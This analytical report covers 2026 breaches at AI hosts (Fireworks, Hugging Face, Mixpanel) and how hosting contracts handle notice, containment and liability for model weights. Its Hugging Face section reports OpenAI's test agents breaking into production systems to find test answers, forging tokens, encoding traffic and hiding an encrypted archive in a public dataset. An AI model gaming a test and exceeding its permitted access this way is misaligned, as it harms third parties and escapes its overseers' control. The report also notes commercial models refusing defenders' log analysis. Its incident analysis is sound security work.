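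A warning from the cloud provider on 23 October might have done more good than anything Fireworks did on 24 October. It is not clear when the provider discovered its own breach, but if it knew that day and had told Fireworks at once, Fireworks could have cut the connection before the intruders used it. Sub-hosts must be required to give notice within hours, because the intruders needed only a day to get from one company to the next. A sub-host with 72 hours to give notice could have met its deadline two days after the damage was done.

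#### What Notion learned, and when

Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort users' AI queries by type for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The intruders obtained chat transcripts connected with Insights. *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, traces the loss to the breach at the cloud provider. If that is right, Fireworks had known about the intrusion for nine days when it first told Notion on the evening of 2 November.

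The first notice was also misleading. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, developers initially believed the incident involved only synthetic (made-up) test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer records. Notion did not have a confirmed list of the compromised data until 8 November, and it began telling its own customers the next day.

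On the morning of 3 November, before it had an accurate account of the loss, which still looked harmless, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all the files it had stored there. This protected the files from further intrusion, but it also risked destroying evidence of which chats the intruders had taken, which had not yet been established. Notion may have kept copies elsewhere.

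A better inventory could have shortened the six days between the first notice and the confirmed list. The mistake may have happened because people expect development machines to hold only test data. A host that already keeps a record of which customers' files are on each machine can determine within hours whose files were on a breached one.

According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the transcripts came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Most carried no author's name or workspace number, and nobody could attribute them to particular customers. But they kept everything that users had typed, including any password or access key pasted into a chat. Users could have made the stolen keys useless by replacing them, but they had no reason to do so for the 16 days between 24 October and 9 November. The missing names protect users from the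 thief, but presumably also make it harder for Notion to work out whom to warn.

### How a key held by Fireworks led to Cursor's marketplace

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. The intruders obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the storage area's contents. It held records of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of the records contained other credentials in readable form, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

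With those credentials, the intruders got into several outside software services that Cursor used, where they found archived source code, some customer support data, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company revoked the Fireworks key, replaced the exposed credentials, and shut down some internal services as a precaution. But the intruders already had a credential for publishing extensions on Cursor's marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

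On 29 October the intruders used it to plant altered copies of the extension for Anthropic's Claude Code. The copies stayed on the marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and up to 5,000 users may have received them, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The altered extension collected details of each user's machine and tried to install a backdoor that would let the intruders log in remotely. Cursor said that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The intruders did not alter Anthropic's own version.

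Cursor's key to the storage area was read-only, but the files contained credentials with wider permissions, and within a few steps the intruders could publish software to thousands of people. A host that classifies its customers' keys by what each key can do directly will underestimate the risk of a key like this one.

Revoking the key could not undo the access it had already given. The risk is different with keys that thieves use to run AI models at a victim's expense. Wiz traced two companies whose keys had leaked through one of the platforms attacked that autumn. In both cases somebody tested the stolen key within 30 minutes, Infobae reports, but heavy use began only on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. A warning on the third day would have come in time to prevent most of the loss, which Wiz put at more than $100,000 for the two companies together. A thief with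 a key to a storage area has no reason to wait and may copy everything on the first visit, so the notice period for that kind of key has to be much shorter.

Cursor disclosed the altered extension on 30 October, blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November, and traced the attack to Fireworks in a statement on 13 November. Network Security Magazine does not say when Fireworks warned Cursor or which of the two breaches exposed the key. Fireworks discovered the breach 23 days before the extension was planted if it was the first, or five days before if it was the second. Even in the second case, notice within 72 hours of discovery would have reached Cursor two days before the extension appeared. That would probably have been too late to protect the session records, but Cursor might have had time to find and replace the credentials in them.

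### Fireworks' promise not to keep data

Fireworks advertises zero data retention, a policy of not storing the content that passes through a service. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the policy applies by default to Fireworks' inference service and some of its training tools. In its 9 November update, Fireworks said it had no evidence that prompts, outputs or inference traffic had leaked.

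Yet the intruders did obtain prompts and outputs, in Notion's chat transcripts. Both statements can be true, because a policy of not retaining live requests would not cover files that a customer uploads for a separate job. Notion had sent transcripts to Fireworks for sorting, and it still had files stored there on the morning of 3 November, when it deleted them. The distinction would matter little to Notion's users. A customer that wants the promise to hold for its chats has to make it apply to them whichever of the host's services handles them.

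To train a customer's model, Fireworks needs a copy of the customer's data, or at least a key to where the customer stores it, and an intruder at Fireworks can use either. Lin had told Observer a few months before the breaches that a company's data gives it a lasting advantage "because it cannot be copied", but she meant, reasonably, that a competitor can't reproduce what a company has learned from its own users.

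Besides replacing credentials, the company removed unnecessary privileges, isolated affected systems and tightened the controls on creating new credentials. It also suspended the features that let customers upload and download datasets for some jobs, and moved certain training work to an environment with extra network and storage protection, as 杨 describes. These last measures make it harder to take data out, and most of them would have been more useful before 24 October. They also took away part of the service customers were paying for. A contract should settle whether a host may do this during a breach, since a host that fears a claim for lost service has a reason to keep such features running.

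### The Mixpanel breach a year earlier

A similar delay had affected OpenAI in 2025. Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website, discovered on 9 November that an intruder had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating and, according to OpenAI, shared the dataset on 25 November, so OpenAI waited 16 days after the discovery to see what the intruder had taken.

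ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the dataset held users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. It contained no passwords or access keys, so users could only watch for fraudulent messages that used this information. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and later stopped using the company altogether.

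A security adviser quoted by ITPro praised OpenAI for acting swiftly, and OpenAI seems to have moved fast once it had the data. By then, though, users had already lost the 16 days. OpenAI knew what kinds of data it sent to Mixpanel, so it could have warned every user who might be affected as soon as it heard of the investigation. It needed the dataset to warn only those who were affected.

### Which delays a deadline would have shortened

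The published dates give these intervals for Uber, Notion and OpenAI. Cursor is missing because the date of its first notice is unknown.

| Interval | Uber | Notion | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's discovery to first notice | 3 days | 9 days | Unknown |
| First notice to accurate account of the loss | 4 days, through Uber's own investigation | 6 days | Unknown |
| Total from discovery to accurate account | 7 days | 15 days | 16 days |
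| First notice to disconnection | None, according to Uber | Overnight | Unknown |

Notion's nine-day wait for a notice is the clearest case for a fixed limit. Fireworks detected the intrusion on 24 October, so a limit of 72 hours from discovery would have produced a notice by 27 October, six days sooner. Other customers would have gained more time. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks told customers about the second breach on 9 November, 13 days after such a limit would have expired. Fireworks would not have known on 27 October exactly whose files the intruders had taken, but it knew that somebody had run an unauthorised program on its development machines. Notion acted overnight on a notice that contained little more than that.

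The same limit would not have helped Uber, which received its notice about 72 hours after the discovery. Even a 24-hour limit might have failed, because the notice could have arrived on 7 October after the thief had finished. Uber needed Fireworks to revoke the credentials within hours, or to warn it as soon as Fireworks saw that someone had read the environment variables.

Other delays came from investigation, and a host cannot report what it has not yet found, whatever the deadline. Investigation took six of Notion's fifteen days and probably much of OpenAI's sixteen. A contract can still shorten the work by requiring the host to hand over its logs with the first notice, so that the customer can start looking immediately. Uber took only four days to establish that the intruders had reached personal data, apparently because it could examine its own storage, while Fireworks took a month to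 correct its public account. Customers could in turn agree to report what they find, since Uber's discovery of 13 October would have mattered to everyone who had read Fireworks' bulletin.

A strict deadline might also produce more bad notices, because a host that has to write something within a day may guess. Even after nine days, Fireworks told Notion that the data involved was synthetic. But the harm came from that reassurance, which Fireworks could have left out until it had checked whether real data was involved. It could still have named the machines that the intruders had reached and the keys that customers should replace.

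A time limit on the host also does not shorten a customer's own delay. Uber dated its letters to drivers 10 November, 34 days after the theft. Fireworks' late warning accounts for two of those days and Uber's investigation for four. The other 28 passed after Uber knew that the intruders had reached its drivers' personal information.

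## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Three months before the Fireworks breaches, intruders had access to Hugging Face's systems for a weekend. The company stores public models and datasets that anyone can download, and private ones that only their owners and invited users can open. An intruder might steal the private files, or alter a popular public model and harm everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

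The intruders were AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not intended the breach, and neither company knew whose agents they were until 20 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July | The agents begin to break into Hugging Face's production systems |
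| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were responsible |
| Monday 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |

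According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative control of several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours, so a 24-hour limit for containment would have been too long.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority or connected them in time. If the first alert came on Saturday 11 July, a 72-hour limit starting then would have expired on Tuesday 14 July, two days before the public notice. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

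### What the agents reached and what Hugging Face replaced

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. The technical timeline followed 11 days later. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had read some records of search queries.

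OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte test file, which takes six seconds to download at one gigabit a second. A tight limit on outbound traffic would have made the theft take hours, but Hugging Face could hardly impose one on its whole platform, because its business is sending out large files. It did have records of network traffic, and noze reports that they were good enough to rule out bulk copying from one internal database.

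The agents also encrypted a private archive and stored it in a public Hugging Face dataset. A recovery clause should therefore require a host to search its own public storage for stolen files and delete them.

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines and fixed the flaws that had let the agents in. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, and promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". That phrase doesn't specify who decides what is required. A contract can settle this by defining an affected customer as one whose files or keys were on a system that the intruder reached.

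Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. Unlike its 2024 notice, this one doesn't mention data protection authorities, perhaps because the company had not yet found that the agents had reached personal data.

### Giving notice before anyone knew who the intruder was

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July, regardless of what the law required, when it did not yet know who had attacked it or which language model the agents ran on. According to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, Hugging Face had already told the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about OpenAI's agents.

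If a contract had given Hugging Face 72 hours to give notice after it identified the intruder, that period would have started on 20 July. The company could have waited until 23 July, a week after it actually gave notice. Customers would have gained nothing from the extra week, because they had to replace the same tokens whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI laboratory had them.

The public notice also helped to identify the intruder. It prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face, at first only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials even without the notice. But a host that says nothing publicly until it knows who attacked it also withholds the news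 from people who may be able to identify the attacker.

Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, points out that a victim may have to make decisions with legal consequences before it has the facts. Whether an insurer pays, or whether a firm must report an incident at all, may depend on who was behind it. (He counts five days of uncertainty because he dates the detection to 16 July. Hugging Face wrote that day that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and it had cut off access on the 13th, so the uncertainty lasted at least a week.)

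This is difficult for the host, but it doesn't justify delaying the first notice. Cameron draws a comparison with CTS, an IT supplier to British law firms that was breached in November 2023. The breach disrupted between 80 and 200 firms. Nobody ever publicly named the attacker, so a duty to notify that depended on attribution would never have taken effect.

A host can leave the intruder's identity and any other findings for a later notice. The first notice needs some care because the intruder may be connected with a customer, as it was here. The host can tell every customer which keys to replace without telling them all how it detected the attack.

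### Checking whether an intruder altered the models

Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It was more definite about its own software, describing its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of programs) as "verified clean". According to noze, the packages and images matched their expected digests. A digest, or hash, is a checksum that makes it hard for an attacker to alter a file undetected.

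The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The host records the hash when a developer uploads a model, then recalculates it after a breach and compares the two. If the host can read one gigabyte a second, checking a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes.

An intruder with administrative control might replace both the model and the recorded hash, and the two would still match. The host should therefore keep the hash on a system that its ordinary administrators can't change, and the developer should keep its own copy.

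A digital signature also protects against this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the model can calculate a new hash but can't sign it without the private key, so that key must stay off the host's machines. In July the agents obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, made a valid token of their own, and used it to download the 731-megabyte test file. If a host held its customers' model-signing keys, an intruder could use them to sign an altered model in the same way.

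Neither check can show whether a model was safe when its developer uploaded it. Rohit Valia, whose company Tumeryk sells trust scores for AI models, told SC Media that organisations should also test models for changes in behaviour. Such tests are useful when no trustworthy hash exists, but an intruder could make a model misbehave only in response to a rare phrase that a tester might never try. Comparing the model's hash with a trustworthy one would reveal the change at once.

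Checking the files that remain after a breach may not be enough either. The agents had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, and noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working versions of the code). But OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automated process. The proposal never became part of the released software, and somebody deleted the branch. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only the code and branches that remained. A clause should require the host to examine the history of changes, including deleted ones.

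If a host finds an altered model, it has to warn the people who downloaded it, since they are the ones in danger, and not just the model's owner, as it would after a theft of private weights. Those people may have no contract with the host, so it needs download records to know whom to warn. The host can restore the original within minutes, but it can't remove the altered version from other people's computers.

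The host also needs a clean copy to restore. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the security company Sysdig had found ransomware aimed at trained AI models, whose owners may not have backups. A matching hash can confirm that a backup is intact, but the backup must already exist and have been kept out of the intruder's reach.

### Investigation tools that work during an attack

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, far too many for its staff to read one by one. They first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's report, quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack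 report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

Containment also depended on reading the records properly. According to noze, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them, because the agents had encoded their traffic. A host that replaced only the credentials found by that search could have left most of the exposed ones working. A contract should therefore treat investigation tools as part of containment and require the host to have them before a breach.

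Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines. The security training organisation SANS agrees, and doesn't think a procedure for requesting exceptions from a commercial provider is an adequate substitute. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had arranged this in advance, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have depended on OpenAI's permission and sent OpenAI its records of the attack.

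The contract could require the host to show once a year that it can analyse a large sample of real attack records within a few hours, on machines separate from those an intruder might control. It needn't name a model. If the contents of the records are already known, the test would also reveal mistakes. SANS notes that Hugging Face's records contained the agents' own commentary and test code that looked like malicious software, so a model could easily report damage that had not happened.

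A small host that can't afford the hardware for this could retain outside investigators who have it, under an agreement signed before any breach. Every host also needs a way for its responders to communicate that doesn't depend on its own network. The agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and an intruder who can read the responders' messages will know what they plan to shut down next.

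### Modal Labs and a customer's open application

The agents ran much of the attack from a machine at Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power for AI. One of Modal's customers had published an application on its platform that ran code for anyone on the internet without requiring a login. Modal said the agents had stayed inside that customer's container and had affected no other customer.

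Hugging Face amended its technical timeline on 29 July to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. Forlini describes the update as quiet. A Modal customer who had read only the first version might have started replacing keys unnecessarily. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that companies should date their corrections so that readers can see what changed. That seems right, and a contract could easily require it.

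| Question | Hugging Face | Modal |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the weakness? | In the host's own data-processing software | In a customer's application |
| What did the agents reach? | Several internal clusters and five customer datasets | One customer's container |
| Who could end their access? | Hugging Face | Modal or its customer |
| Who should pay for the response? | Hugging Face | The customer, unless Modal ignored a warning |

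Modal has a good case for not paying. It says it never leaves these applications open by default, and it gives customers tools to require a login and restrict outgoing traffic. A host that did leave them open by default would share the blame. The Hugging Face column is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the platform before they broke in.

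Whoever pays, only Modal can stop the application and save its logs if the customer doesn't answer. An ordinary breach clause might not require Modal to do either, because the trigger would be unauthorised access to the host's systems, and this application was designed to let strangers run code. The contract needs a separate trigger for signs that someone is using a customer's application to attack others. It should also protect the host from a claim for lost service if the host suspends the application in good faith.

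The target of an attack usually has no contract with either company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine at Modal while stopping the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct what had happened. Another victim might have to ask the host for the logs, and the host could refuse because they belong to its customer. A hosting contract can address this by allowing the host to give a victim the relevant logs without the customer's consent.

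## What hosting contracts promise and what developers' safety policies demand

A host has contractual duties after a breach only if its contract includes them. Most cloud customers accept standard terms that the cloud company publishes and can revise. Frontier developers are big enough to negotiate their own terms, but outsiders seldom see the results. Under the standard terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer may not reveal even that it is negotiating. The published terms show what a host offers customers who don't negotiate, and a small developer may have to accept them.

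### Weights as "content" and "customer data"

AWS's customer agreement, updated on 1 June 2026, defines content as software, data, text, audio, video or images. A weights file is plainly data. A customer's content also includes any results the customer computes from what it uploaded. This helps a developer that trains a model on rented machines, because the finished weights are created there and the developer never uploads them.

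Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* uses the equivalent term "Customer Data". An earlier version, the *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)*, defined this as data that the customer provides through the services, unless the main agreement gave another meaning. A finished model that a developer uploads clearly fits that definition. If the developer trained the model on Google's machines, Google could argue that the developer had provided only the code and the training data. The developer would have a good reply, that its own software saved the weights to its own account. But it could avoid the dispute if the contract listed weights, including partly trained copies, as Customer Data.

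AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, which includes model weights. It also promises not to look at or use that content except to run the service or comply with the law. Customers must configure the services properly, protect their accounts and keep backups. Nothing in the customer agreement requires AWS to tell a customer about a breach.

### When the host has to give notice

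AWS's duty to notify customers of security incidents comes from a separate document, a data processing addendum that becomes part of the contract when a customer uses AWS services to process "Customer Data". The addendum for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by staff in the European Union, defines that term as the personal data that a customer uploads (AWS, 2025). AWS must notify the customer of a security incident "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it, but only events that affect personal data count as security incidents.

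Elsewhere in the same terms, AWS promises to help secure all of a customer's content, to keep it in the EU, and to give staff outside the EU no technical means of reaching it, but its duty to give notice covers only personal data. If an intruder copied a weights file from a storage area that held nothing else, the addendum would not require AWS to tell the developer, though it would if the intruder also opened a list of employees' email addresses stored there.

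AWS would probably warn a large customer of a breach even if the contract didn't require it, because its business depends on customers trusting it with their data. But a developer with no right to notice would have no grounds for complaint if the warning came late.

Google's duty is broader. It must notify a customer "promptly and without undue delay" after becoming aware of an incident that affects any customer data, personal or not. It must also promptly take reasonable steps to minimise the harm. This is a containment duty, but it has no deadline. The notice must describe which of the customer's resources the incident affected, what Google has done, and what it recommends the customer do. Google can send what it knows first and the rest later.

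A notice of this kind would have been more useful to Notion than the one Fireworks sent, which described real chats as synthetic data. Google doesn't promise to examine customers' files to determine which laws apply to them, but this matters little to a developer. Once the developer knows which storage area the intruder reached, it can check for itself whether the weights were there.

Google's duty may not cover every sub-host. It applies when a breach of Google's security affects data on systems Google manages or controls. Google's NetApp Volumes storage service keeps customers' data on servers owned by another company, NetApp. If an intruder got in through NetApp's network, Google might argue that its own security had not failed. A developer should ask for a duty that covers any machine holding its weights, whoever owns it.

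Both companies' notification periods start when the host becomes "aware", and both use the phrase "without undue delay", which European data protection law made common. Neither term is easy to apply to a weekend like the one at Hugging Face, when several systems raised alerts and nobody gave them enough priority. A host might say it became aware when a person understood the alerts, while its customer would say the first alert was enough. Even if they agreed on when the period started, they could disagree about whether a day's delay was undue.

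#### How notices travel

Under the European addendum, AWS can send a security notice to any of the customer's administrators, by any means it chooses. A developer may have dozens of administrators, and some won't be working at night or on weekends. The contract should name a security contact who is always on call and require the host to notify that person by both phone and email.

Notice from a customer to AWS is slower. A customer giving AWS formal notice under the customer agreement has to deliver it by hand or send it by fax, courier, or registered or certified mail. A notice that a developer sends by fax or overnight courier on a Friday takes effect on Monday. The developer would also telephone AWS's security staff, but if it negotiates a clause requiring the host to act within four hours of notice, the clause should say that a telephone call counts as notice.

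The confidentiality clause could also limit what a developer shares after a breach. AWS treats non-public information about its technology as confidential, and a customer may use it only in connection with its own use of the services. If AWS tells a developer how an intruder got in, the developer may hesitate to give a second host of the same weights the details that host needs to look for the same intruder. An exception for sharing signs of intrusion with other hosts and investigators would solve this.

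### What the customer can check afterwards

AWS hires outside auditors for its European cloud at least once a year and shows customers the report under a confidentiality agreement. A customer that wants its own audit must instruct AWS to carry out that same audit. If AWS refuses a request for anything else, the customer can end the contract. Google allows customers to conduct their own audits where privacy law requires it, but may charge for them and reject an auditor that competes with Google. Privacy law will seldom apply to a theft of weights, so the developer would usually have to rely on the annual reports.

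Such reports describe how a host's controls work in general, so they don't show how much data left a particular machine during a break-in. A developer needs the egress records for that, but neither company's terms give customers a right to the host's own copy after a breach.

Recovery can also take longer than a developer expects. If a developer deletes its weights from a Google account that an intruder has entered, Google has up to 180 days to remove them from its systems, because large storage systems keep many copies and backups. Until then, somebody may still be able to steal the model from a remaining copy. If the developer had encrypted the weights under a key that only it held, it could make those copies useless the same day by destroying the key.

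### Liability for stolen weights

AWS excludes liability for several kinds of loss, including lost profits, indirect losses and "the value of your content". The last exclusion covers most of what a developer would want to claim after a theft. AWS caps its liability for any other loss at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim.

The cap can be very small because it is based only on fees for the services that gave rise to the claim. If storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a one-terabyte file for a year costs $300. If the thief copied the file from storage, AWS could argue that the cap is $300, even if the developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AWS's chips. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, 260,000 times as much. A developer should ask for a cap based on its whole bill, but a higher cap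 alone would help little while the contract excludes damages for the value of its content. The developer could perhaps recover the cost of an investigation if it first proved that AWS's security measures were unreasonable.

Google lets customers recover only direct damages, under a cap that also refers to 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

If a customer in the EU contracts with AWS's European company, neither the exclusions nor the cap applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A European developer could claim the value of its weights if it proved that AWS had been grossly negligent. Ignoring an intruder for three weeks might count as gross negligence, but sending an email a day late probably wouldn't. AWS's standard terms don't offer American customers this exception, though the law may limit what any company can exclude.

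The agreement also favors AWS when attacks come from a customer's account. The customer must cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about activity in the account, and AWS may suspend the customer immediately, on notice, if its use of the services endangers AWS or anybody else. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension and gets no credit for the lost service. In a case like the one at Modal, where agents attacked Hugging Face from a customer's open application, these terms would let the host stop the application without worrying about a claim. But they don't require AWS to act, so the target of the attack still depends on AWS choosing to do so.

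### Standard terms further down the chain

Suppose a developer hires an inference company that rents machines from AWS on the standard terms. The developer can't enforce the inference company's contract with AWS, because AWS excludes claims by third parties. The inference company may have promised to notify the developer within 24 hours of any breach affecting its weights. But if AWS has to report only breaches of personal data, the inference company may never hear of a theft at AWS, and its 24-hour deadline may never start. This is worse than having two successive 72-hour limits, which can delay notice by six days, because AWS would have no deadline for reporting the theft.

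Under the European terms, AWS accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' failures if they cause AWS to break its own promises. AWS also imposes its data protection duties on suppliers that process personal data in the same way it does. This second term is a proper flow-down clause, but it can pass on only the duties AWS has accepted.

AWS is more demanding as a buyer. Its security policy for professional services suppliers gives it the right to specify safeguards according to how sensitive the information is. A developer could reasonably ask AWS for the same right, with model weights in the most sensitive class.

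### A model contract for buyers of AI services

In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO), an American trade association, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, which contains model contract wording for companies that buy AI services. The toolkit provides opening positions that favour the customer and, on many points, a fallback that a supplier might accept. Bridge, Costales and colleagues wrote it, and several of them work for large buyers, including Caterpillar and Capital One.

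Their definition of an "AI Security Incident" names unauthorised access to model weights. It also includes attempts to extract a model, so it would probably cover distillation, which an ordinary breach clause would not. The supplier must tell the customer within 24 hours of discovering an actual or reasonably suspected incident.

Under the fallback, the supplier has 72 hours after confirming the incident to notify the customer. Bridge and colleagues warn that this may leave the customer too little time to meet its own legal deadlines. Starting the clock at confirmation could delay the notice by far more than the extra 48 hours. Fireworks detected its second breach on 24 October, so the opening position would have required a notice by 25 October. Notion had no confirmed list of its lost data until 8 November. If "confirmation" meant confirming that the intruders had taken Notion's data, the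 fallback would have allowed Fireworks to wait until 11 November, nine days after it gave its first notice.

Bridge and colleagues advise any customer that accepts the fallback to ask for a preliminary notice immediately on suspicion of a breach and confirmed details within 72 hours. This is a sensible fix, though the contract should specify a number of hours instead of "immediately". They also expect suppliers to ask for "without undue delay" instead of a fixed limit, and for summary reports instead of audits. AWS and Google already include much the same provisions in their published terms.

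| Part of the duty | AWS's European cloud | Google Cloud | IPO opening position | IPO fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach affecting personal data | Breach affecting any customer data | Actual or suspected incident, including access to weights | The same kinds of incident |
| Clock start | Awareness | Awareness | Discovery | Confirmation |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | "Promptly and without undue delay" | 24 hours | 72 hours |
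| Required act | Notify and take appropriate measures | Notify and take reasonable steps to minimise harm | Notify; have a tested response plan | The same |
| Recipient | Customer's administrators | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Proof | Annual audit report | Description of affected resources; annual audit reports | Audit after the incident | The same |
| Remedy | Capped damages | Capped damages | No fixed sum for late notice | No fixed sum for late notice |

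#### Adapting the wording for a developer

The IPO wording is written for a supplier that owns the model and a customer that pays to use it. A developer that rents machines is the customer, but it brings its own model. The toolkit defines the "AI Model" as the one that the supplier makes available, so a theft of the developer's weights might not count as an AI security incident. The developer would have to rely on the toolkit's term "Security Event", which covers unauthorised access to data that the customer owns and gives to the supplier. As with Google, somebody could then dispute whether the developer "gave" the host a model that it had trained on the host's machines. A developer that borrows this wording should define the protected model as its own weights, wherever they were created.

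The wording needs less revision for a business that has a host adapt a public model. Bridge and colleagues treat the adapted version as the customer's confidential information, and their definition of an incident mentions the data used to adapt the model, which may be more valuable than the adapted version.

Containment is the weakest part for either kind of customer. The supplier must have a written, regularly tested plan to "promptly identify, contain, investigate, eradicate, and recover from" an incident, but has no deadline for carrying it out. A host that took three days to shut out an intruder might comply, even though the intruder could have copied the weights within hours.

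The toolkit does remove one reason for a host to delay. It suggests that suppliers keep their services available 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Disconnecting machines for an afternoon to stop a theft would exceed that limit, but the toolkit does not count emergency maintenance as downtime if the supplier reasonably needs it for security, so the host would not face a penalty.

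Their audit terms also go further than Google's or AWS's. The customer can audit the supplier once a year and again after an incident, and can interview the supplier's staff. The supplier must keep logs of access to the customer's data that are good enough for a forensic investigation. A developer should also require the supplier to keep egress records and to hand over the logs with the first notice.

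Bridge and colleagues point out that a model's weights can contain personal data that is hard to remove. A developer whose contract requires notice only for breaches of personal data could therefore argue that the theft of weights containing such data requires notice too. The argument might work, but the developer would have to assert that its own model contains other people's personal information, and its lawyers may prefer to forgo notice rather than say so.

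### Anthropic's policy and the host's own staff

Several developers publish safety policies that describe how they will protect their most capable models. These policies commit the developer but not the host. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. This requirement set no time limit for a partner to contain or report a breach, so Anthropic would have had to obtain one by contract.

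The same standard led to an argument about who counts as an insider. Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, but excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that aim. The policy defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

A critic argued online that this definition fits many people who don't work for Anthropic, because managers and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can access the machines that run Claude or could order someone else to. If they are insiders, Anthropic's security standard didn't require protection against some of the people with the strongest motive to take its weights, since their companies build competing models. Otherwise, the standard required Anthropic to be protected against them, and the critic doubted that it was.

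An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, a partner's employee who has access to the machines but no permission to use the weights is an ordinary attacker, so the standard covers him. The Anthropic employee believed the company met the standard against such people, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded insider as a security incident. He couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to "systems" if it meant access to weights.

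The critic seems to have made the stronger argument about the wording, but another participant argued that a cloud executive couldn't actually take the weights. AWS designed Nitro, the system underneath its servers, so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Both can be right, because Nitro may well stop an administrator at a keyboard but not a skilled team that can take a server apart undisturbed.

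A breach clause can avoid defining who is an insider by describing forbidden actions. A host's engineer may have permission to maintain the machine that holds the weights, but nobody's job requires copying them to a laptop. A clause triggered by any transfer of the weights to a machine that the developer hasn't approved covers engineers, executives and outside intruders. It also settles whether a copy made with valid credentials is "unauthorised".

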